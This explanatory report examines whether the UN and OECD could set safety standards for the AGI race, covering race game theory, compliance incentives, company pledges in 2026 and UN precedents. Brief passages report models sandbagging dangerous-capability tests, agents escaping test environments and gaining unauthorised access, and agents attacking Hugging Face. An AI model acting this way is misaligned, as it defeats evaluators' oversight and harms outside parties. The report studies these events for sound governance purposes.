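# Safety standards for the AGI race through the UN and the OECD: feasibility and precedents

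## What would it mean for the UN or the OECD to set safety standards for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Several companies say they intend to build one. A safety standard for AGI would be an agreed rule on what those companies must do, show or avoid before they train or release a model. An international standard would ideally apply to all of them, wherever they work. Two existing organisations that could write one are the United Nations (UN), to which nearly every state belongs, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly rich members.

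Members of the UN and the OECD can produce a text that sets safety standards, but neither organisation builds or licenses AI models. Whether the text changes anything at a company depends on the kind of rule it contains and on what legislators and managers then do.

### AGI, frontier models and the race

There is no agreed test for AGI. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collects many definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging" (on a par with unskilled people at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). Others set a financial threshold, such as $100 billion in profits. METR itself uses a demanding working definition, which is AI that can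 do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including on complicated projects that take months.

Differing views on AGI matter once a legal duty depends on the term. Glenn (2026), in slides on AGI and the UN General Assembly, divides AGI into three stages and notes that some people think the earliest has already arrived. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, noted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that opinions differ on when, or even whether, AGI will come. If a duty began "once a developer has AGI", governments would disagree about whether it was already in force.

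A more workable term is the frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a frontier model is a foundation model (a large, broadly trained model on which people build many applications) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 30,000 such chips running without a pause would need about 39 days. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, whose writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed figure for computation. With a computation threshold, a developer knows before training starts whether the rule applies. Capability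 is closer to the actual danger, but it can't be measured until the model exists.

"Race" here means a competition in which being first is worth so much that developers or states are tempted to give up safety for speed. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". In a race to the bottom, competitors keep weakening rules because each fears losing to a laxer rival.

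A safety standard for AGI has to cover a handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of these models. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

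### Three kinds of safety standard

A *process rule* prescribes steps, such as testing every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. An inspector can fairly easily check whether the tests took place. But a developer can run every test, get alarming results, publish them and release the model anyway without breaking the rule.

A *performance rule* prescribes a result and leaves the method to the developer. An AI version might require a developer to show that a model raises an untrained person's chance of making a biological weapon by no more than a stated amount. Such a rule directly addresses the harm people worry about, but governments must be able to agree on the limit and outsiders must trust the measurement. The United Nations panel notes that independent third parties assess the safety of medicines and aircraft in a standardised way, but finds that assurance about AI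 still depends largely on developers' goodwill.

A *limit* forbids going past a threshold until agreed safeguards exist. The threshold can be an amount of training computation or a capability, such as carrying out AI research without human help. Companies have already set limits for themselves in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, under which a company applies certain protections before going on if a model reaches a certain capability. Because each company sets its own threshold, it can also change it. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2026). The same passage describes most such risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

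A capability threshold can be less strict than a limit. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission suggested an international institution that would, among other tasks, convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Nobody would have to stop work unless the states at that meeting decided so.

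In practice, a text will mix these kinds of rules. For risks with widespread consequences that are hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends evaluations before deployment (a process rule) together with capability thresholds set in advance. It also wants operators to remain able to roll a system back or shut it down.

### Technical standards, laws and treaties

Engineers use the word "standard" more narrowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards institutes that publishes technical specifications, which companies follow by choice or because a customer or a law requires it. An ISO standard could specify how to run and document a dangerous-capability test so that results from different laboratories are comparable, but it could not by itself stop anyone from releasing a model.

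A law binds companies within the jurisdiction whose legislators passed it, and regulators and courts enforce it. California's bill is a law in this sense, and it applies only within California's jurisdiction. A treaty creates duties between the states that join it, and it normally affects a company only after the company's own government has turned those duties into national law. States also adopt many international texts that create no legal duty and only set out what governments intend or recommend.

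Treaties, national laws and technical standards can work together. For example, a treaty might oblige every member state to require independent evaluation of frontier models, national laws would then impose that requirement on developers, and a technical standard would describe a competent evaluation. People who argue for "UN standards" or "OECD standards" on AGI may mean very different things, such as a recommendation by ministers or a licensing treaty.

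### Who decides at the UN and at the OECD

The UN has 193 member states, including the United States and China, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Security Council has fifteen members, and the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each hold a veto. The Secretary-General can issue warnings and make proposals, as Guterres has done on AI, but cannot impose rules on member states or companies.

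The UN's name also appears on work that its members have not adopted as policy. The Assembly created the scientific panel in 2025 to assess evidence, and its forty experts serve in a personal capacity and do not prescribe policy. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) reports that a different panel, on AGI, recommended a certification system for safe AGI and consideration of a UN convention and an agency. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly convened that panel. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) explains that this council consists of the Assembly's former presidents. The AGI panel's experts can advise the Assembly but have no vote there.

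The OECD is a smaller and more uniform body. Its 38 members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, but not China. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists China as one of five Key Partners, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Key Partners join policy discussions and supply data for the organisation's statistics, but they have no seat on the Council. The OECD's *Organisational structure* describes the Council as the decision-making body, with one representative from each member country and one from the European Union. More than 300 committees and other expert bodies do the preparatory work, supported by a secretariat of over 3,500 people in Paris.

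The OECD says its Council makes decisions by consensus. The United States, where most frontier developers work, can therefore block a text, while China, which is not a member, has no say. In the UN General Assembly, both countries have a vote and neither has a veto. The OECD and the UN also have quite different instruments for creating binding obligations or weaker commitments.

### One rule, from a text to a company

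The call that the President of the Republic of Finland published comes close to the rule "no release without independent evaluation". It asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. It is not yet that rule, because the protocols belong to the companies and the call does not specify who makes the testing mandatory or what happens after a bad result.

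States negotiating a stricter version would have to agree on whether "release" means a public launch, a sale to a few selected customers, or use by the company's own engineers. They would also have to agree on who counts as independent. A consultancy that depends on contracts from three developers is not part of any of them, but it has reasons to keep them happy. Diplomats often get past such disagreements with vague wording, which leaves each government free to choose the interpretation that burdens its own companies least.

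Each state must next write the rule into national law. If one legislature copied California's threshold of 10^26 operations and another used a list of capabilities, a very efficient model could be covered by the second law but not the first. The law also has to give some authority the power to demand access and block a release, and that authority needs staff who understand what they are examining. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for matters such as deployment controls or incident reporting.

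Evaluators depend on the developer for nearly everything. According to the United Nations panel, the companies under evaluation largely design the methods, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers may be misled, because some models can recognise a test and may deliberately underperform when it measures dangerous capabilities. One possible remedy is to train a detector on the model's internal activations to predict, for instance, whether the model is being honest. If the model is closed, outsiders can check the detector only if the developer gives them access to those activations.

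The company makes the last decision, which is whether to launch. Its managers may face that decision a week before the launch date, when evaluators have reported a worrying but ambiguous result and a rival has just released a comparable product. If the law contains only a process rule, they may go ahead, because the company has complied once it receives the report. Under a performance rule, they have to argue that the result is below the permitted level, and the regulator has to be able to contradict them. Many developers also alter a model after launch, so someone must decide how large a change requires a new evaluation. Mistakenly releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is almost irreversible because the developer can't see how people use the copies or intervene when they misuse them.

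### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

Until 2026, much of this discussion was about future systems. That year AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools and little human supervision, escaped the environments where developers were testing them. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) names Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as the companies whose agents did so. The leaders who signed the September call referred to systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they asked for common standards. Some developers also wanted common rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown. AsiaOne reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said development needed to slow, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join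 them and President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax". The rule traced above applies only at release, so it would not cover agents that escape during testing, as these did. To cover such cases, a standard would have to include conditions for the testing itself.

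## Why does a race lower safety, and what must a standard change?

Managers who want another month of testing may launch anyway because they expect a rival to launch first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how such pressure is likely to leave researchers less time for alignment (making a system pursue what its makers intend), move money away from safety research, and make developers more secretive. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this happens and what would prevent it.

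### A game between two developers

Suppose, for illustration, that two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 units of profit. Each can be careful, which means running every safety check and waiting for the results, or fast, which means skipping some checks. If both make the same choice, they share the market equally. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. There is no danger if both are careful, but if either is fast, there is some chance of a disaster that wipes out both developers' profits. With a 10% chance of disaster, a lone fast developer therefore has an expected profit of 90% of 80, or 72. The table gives the expected profits of A and B, in that order, for two levels of danger.

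| A's choice, B's choice | 10% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| careful, careful | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| fast, careful | 72, 18 | 48, 12 |
| careful, fast | 18, 72 | 12, 48 |
| fast, fast | 45, 45 | 30, 30 |

With a 10% danger, A does better by being fast whatever B does. It gets 72 instead of 50 if B is careful, and 45 instead of 18 if B is fast. B is in the same position, so both are fast and get 45, although they would get 50 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because if A believes B's promise to be careful, A gains 22 by breaking its own promise.

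With a 40% danger, A still does better by being fast if B is fast (30 instead of 12), but now does better by being careful if B is careful (50 instead of 48). Each developer wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game. Credible reassurance is enough in such a game because neither side gains by cheating. With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the danger exceeds 37.5%.

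The size of the prize also affects the incentive to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries rather than two companies, includes a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes all), and puts the catastrophic risk of racing at 15%. In the game above, a 15% danger gives an assurance game only if the only fast developer can expect less than about 59 of the 100 units. A rule that made coming first less profitable would therefore reduce the temptation to cheat.

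However, A needs strong reassurance that B will be careful. At a 40% danger, A gains only 2 units by being careful if B is careful too, but loses 18 if B races, so A has to be at least 90% sure that B will be careful. At a 60% danger, 40% confidence is enough. If A is certain that B is racing, A does better by racing even at a 90% danger, because B has already exposed them both to it. In reality, a second racer would probably add to the danger, so this last result is too pessimistic.

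It is hard to tell which game the real developers are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a company prefers a mutual pause (50) to a mutual race (45). Only in the prisoner's dilemma would it secretly carry on after the others had stopped, and nobody can learn from an interview whether it would.

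The investment analyst Gene Munster cites the prisoner's dilemma and says that "there's no way these companies are going to measurably back off" (Asianet Newsable, *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, 2026). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), reject the claim that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. They think that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Negotiators don't have to settle this disagreement, because penalties large enough for a prisoner's dilemma also work in an assurance game, whereas an exchange of promises fails in a prisoner's dilemma.

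### When does a developer keep a rule?

Now suppose that A and B have agreed to be careful, and that A is considering whether to cheat. Let G be A's gain if nothing goes wrong, H the harm A can expect to suffer from the added danger, p the chance that someone detects the breach, and F the penalty that follows. On average, cheating brings A a net benefit of G − H − pF. A keeps the rule if this is zero or less, which gives the compliance condition:

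p × F + H ≥ G

At a 10% danger, G is 30 (A gets 80 instead of 50) and H is 8 (10% of 80). The expected penalty therefore has to be at least 22. If a fine and a temporary sales ban together cost A 60 units, the result depends on the chance of detection:

- At 20%, the expected penalty is 12. Adding H gives 20, which is less than 30, so A cheats.
- At 40%, the expected penalty is 24. Adding H gives 32, so A keeps the rule. The break-even point is about 37%.
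- At 80%, a penalty of only 27.5 would be enough.
- At 5%, the penalty would have to be 440, more than four times the value of the whole market.

A company can't pay more than it has, so a government can't make up for very poor detection by threatening ever larger fines.

If B is fast rather than careful, A gives up 27 units instead of 22 by staying careful, and the chance of detection needed to keep A to the rule rises from 37% to 45%. The change is greater at a 40% danger, where A needs no threat of a penalty if B is careful but needs at least a 30% chance of detection if B is fast. Leaving one serious competitor outside a standard therefore makes it harder to hold all the others to it.

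H covers only the developer's own loss. If a disaster also cost the public 10,000 units, A would have no financial reason to consider that loss unless a court or regulator could make A pay for it.

The same condition applies to states. A government that lets its companies race may gain tax revenue and military strength, and its penalty might be a loss of trade. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models such races. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race with the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race, where each state must balance power against the risk of catastrophe.

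### *Racing to the Precipice*

A real developer can be careful to any degree and may face several rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that allows for both. In it, several teams compete to build the first AI, which is so powerful that only the winner's project matters. The model has four steps:

1. Each team has a level of skill, which chance picks from anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.
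2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, wins. A team with skill 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with skill 0.8 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.5.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. In the example, the less skilled team wins and the chance of disaster is 70%.

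A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The model covers three states of knowledge. In the simplest, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The drawback is the extra danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the drawback balance at s = µ/(e × n), or at total safety if µ/(e × n) exceeds 1, so more teams or more enmity mean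 less safety.

If every team knows the others' skill, the most skilled team always wins, but only by limiting its own safety. If the leader is ahead by a margin D and chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by lowering its safety to just below s − D. Its expected payoff would then be about s − D, instead of the s × (1 − e) it gets by losing, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up is better off doing this whenever s is greater than D/e, so D/e is the highest safety the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

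In the remaining case, each team knows only its own skill, and less skilled teams take more risk. The table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas for some sample values.

| Setting | Nobody's skill known | Only own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
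| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column. More teams can reduce the danger, however, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

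In every row, the race is safest when developers know no one's skill, not even their own. In three of the four rows, knowing everyone's skill is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. The last row differs because enmity and the importance of skill are both low. If this carries over to real companies, a rule requiring developers to publish what their models can do might increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

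### Which information helps?

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't watch and respond to each other, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, questions of observation and coordination over time don't arise. In their own model, two firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each improvement raises a firm's profit, but the leading firm's improvements also risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

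If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither will go past the point where another step adds more risk than it adds to a firm's profits in percentage terms. For example, a firm might continue if another month of work would bring 3% more profit and a 1% chance of disaster, but both would stop if the figures were reversed. Each knows that if it stopped, its rival would see this and want to stop too. Even so, competition always takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

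A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped changes this. If the delay is very long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops alone achieves nothing. If it is fairly short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Under certain conditions, they overshoot the safe stopping point by an average distance that is at most proportional to the average delay.

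Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection can at first make matters worse because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

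*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about rankings. In its experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a personal risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The experiment and accompanying model linked unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not to attitudes to risk alone. The participants were not running AI companies, but a published ranking would show managers at every company except the leader that they were behind.

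Disclosure rules should treat a developer's conduct differently from its models' capabilities. Rivals need to know quickly whether a company has kept its commitments, for instance whether it finished its tests or stopped a training run. They don't need a detailed account of its unreleased capabilities, which the company could show in confidence to a regulator or independent evaluators. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and the public can't debate dangers it doesn't know about. Keeping rivals completely ignorant of capabilities is also unrealistic, since developers already advertise their models' test scores.

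### What the companies did in 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep up. He gave as reasons that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

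Anthropic also slowed on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

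A company in the simple prisoner's dilemma would not accept these burdens. But they are small compared with what Anthropic wants the law to require of everyone. Anthropic decided to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. One explanation is that Anthropic can accept a longer wait only if its rivals have to wait too. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so the gap could shrink. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks that development should stop altogether.

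Outsiders also have trouble checking what happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The same prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, says that the companies have let the evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

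Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, see no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes Zuckerberg as arguing that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", so developers have a strong reason to fix the problem. Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking other companies to do the same. Huang said a company should pause if it notices a product is unsafe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* adds that Zuckerberg pointed to the "significant liability" AI labs risk if their models cause harm.

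They are claiming that H in the compliance condition is already large enough. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that ignores instructions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar force in recruitment, where other companies became interested in a safety practice after candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outsider during a test, before any customer could have rejected them. Liability would cover part of such a loss, though a catastrophe could easily cost more than a company is worth. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

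Other critics distrust the people proposing the slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he wrote his first essay. A common speed limit would suit a leader because it makes overtaking harder. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, as Asianet Newsable reports. This is a reason for governments to set the limits instead of the leading companies. Amodei himself says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. These legal difficulties could also affect older proposals, such as Alaga and Schuett's in *Coordinated pausing*, under which developers would pause when a model fails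 tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Does talk of a race create the race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised the language of racing in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) because it can help to start the race it describes. Companies still use this language. Anthropic writes of "tools for AI dominance" in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, and warns that Chinese firms could overtake America. An official in Beijing who reads this might reasonably conclude that no American company will slow down.

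In the assurance game with a 40% danger, such an impression can be decisive. A developer that is 95% sure its rival will be careful chooses to be careful too, but one that is only 85% sure chooses to be fast. In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation comes from the payoffs, so more polite language would not remove it. Commercial competition between the American companies is real, whatever they call it. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to governments that would slow down if they trusted each other. An agreement could help them simply by providing reliable information about the other side.

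### Five tests for a standard

A standard restrains a race if it passes five tests, which follow from the compliance condition and the race models.

1. It covers the racers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner's safety level alone decides whether there is a disaster, so careful losers protect nobody. Every developer with a realistic chance of coming first has to be inside the standard, along with the state that could shelter it.

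2. It limits something measurable. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and as Tech Trenches objects, the company itself decides which research counts as that. A government can't penalise a breach if the two sides can reasonably disagree about whether one took place.

3. It makes breaches detectable. This is p in the compliance condition, and it depends on the means of detection that inspectors have. Speed counts as well, because each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model goes on racing until it learns that the other has stopped.

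4. It makes breaches costly. The expected penalty has to exceed what the developer would gain after allowing for its own expected losses, which is 22 units in the example with a 10% danger. A fine can do this, and so can a ban on sales. For a state, the cost might be the loss of trade or of access to chips.

5. It can be revised in time. Suppose that AI which speeds up its own development allows a lone fast developer to take 95 units of the market instead of 80. At a 10% danger, the net gain from cheating rises from 22 to 35.5. With the penalty still at 60, the chance of detection now has to be 59%, so a standard that worked well at 40% would fail even though nobody had weakened it.

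## What can the United Nations do, and what has it done?

A safety standard can be enforced only if someone has the legal power to penalize breaches. The UN has no parliament, and its members mostly have only the duties they accepted by treaty. They can still use four kinds of instrument on AI, from recommendations that any government may ignore to orders that all 193 members must obey.

### Four instruments, from weakest to strongest

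| Instrument | How states adopt it | Whom it binds | Who can block or escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the votes cast, or two-thirds on important questions | No state, except on internal matters such as the UN budget | No single state can block it |
| Treaty negotiated under the Assembly | The Assembly adopts the text, then each state decides whether to join | States that join | Any state can stay out |
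| Agency with rule-making power | A founding treaty, then votes among the agency's members | The agency's members | Any state can stay out or leave, and members can often opt out of a rule |
| Binding Security Council resolution | At least nine of fifteen votes, with no permanent member against | Every UN member | Any of the five permanent members can veto it |

The Assembly can pass a resolution against the wishes of its most powerful members because the resolution is only a recommendation. But the Assembly can also create new UN bodies by resolution, and it has done so for AI.

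A treaty usually begins with such a resolution. The Assembly tells a committee what the treaty should cover, delegates spend some years negotiating the text, the Assembly adopts it, and each government decides whether to ratify it (formally accept it as binding). Governments that oppose a treaty at first sometimes accept it later. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a cybercrime convention that Russia had proposed. Western governments had opposed the idea but joined the negotiations, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the text without a vote.

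States also need a treaty to create an agency with rule-making power, but its members can then change technical rules without ratifying a new treaty each time. The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, can adopt health regulations by majority vote, and these bind every member that doesn't reject them within a fixed period. Governments can still avoid an agency's rules by rejecting them or leaving the agency. The United States rejected a set of amendments in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

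States cannot opt out of a binding Security Council resolution. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it impose duties on all members and order sanctions or authorise force against a state that defies it. The Council can act within days if the permanent members agree. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain instead of vetoing it.

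### Resolution 1540 and legislation by the Council

The Security Council normally deals with a particular war or country, but resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, was closer to legislation. A network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad, and governments feared that terrorists would buy it next. Existing weapons treaties dealt mainly with states' own actions and bound only the states that had joined.

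Resolution 1540 bars every state from helping private groups or individuals obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid these groups and individuals to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help others do so. They must control the relevant materials too, for instance with secure storage, border checks and export licences. A Security Council committee collects reports from governments on their compliance. When the resolution was adopted, several states objected that fifteen governments had no right to write laws for all the others.

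The Council could in principle pass a similar resolution on AI, for example one requiring every state to forbid the release of a frontier model without independent evaluation. But the permanent members agreed to resolution 1540 partly because it let them keep their own nuclear weapons and targeted private buyers and sellers, whom they all wanted to stop. A limit on frontier models would restrict companies in the United States and China, and either government could veto it.

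Enforcement would be a problem even if neither did. The committee relies heavily on governments' reports about themselves, and it can't punish a state that does nothing. Sanctions would need another Council decision, which a permanent member could veto to protect itself or an ally. In the compliance condition, the chance of detection and the penalty would both be small for the states that matter most in the race.

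### How a cloning treaty became a declaration

Talks on human cloning between 2001 and 2005 went wrong in a different way. France and Germany proposed a convention against reproductive cloning, which means cloning a human being to produce a baby. Hardly any government wanted to allow that. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which the United Kingdom, Belgium and several Asian countries wanted to keep legal.

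Neither group would accept the other's treaty. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. A year later the delegates gave up on a treaty and pursued a declaration instead. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members at the time voted for it. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Each government could decide what that covered, and the British government said its policy on research would not change.

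The states agreed on a narrow ban on cloning but failed to secure it because they argued about a broader one. Something similar could happen to an AI treaty if one group of states wanted to ban only models that help to make biological weapons and another insisted on including access to chips or rules on military AI. Disputes over AI may be easier to settle in one respect, since negotiators can bargain over money and technology more easily than over convictions about embryos. But they may be harder to settle in another, because AI has companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars behind it and cloning did not.

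### What the Assembly has agreed on AI

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. All 193 members adopted it by consensus in March 2024, according to SAPO 24's *ONU aprova primeira resolução para Inteligência Artificial mais segura e fiável*. The resolution asked states to promote safe and reliable AI systems for purposes such as reducing poverty and improving health. In July the Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping developing countries gain access to AI. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 states supported it.

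That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Resolution 79/325, also adopted by consensus, set the terms for both in August 2025. According to the United Nations record of its adoption, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries), emphasised help with building capacity and "full inclusion" in decisions. None of these texts limits what a developer may train or release.

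### The Scientific Panel

The Secretary-General chose the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. No country may have more than two members. The American members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and the Chinese members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

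The United States let resolution 79/325 pass in 2025 but demanded a vote when the Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and 72 member states cast no vote. WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the American delegate as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Ukraine objected only to the Russian member. The American vote did not stop the experts from starting work. Their terms run until February 2029, according to the United Nations record *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

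The Panel summarises existing research on non-military AI once a year and documents where scientists agree and disagree. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), it describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". It has no right to enter a laboratory, demand a company's test results or tell a government what to do, which is hard to reconcile with the American complaint that it amounts to regulation.

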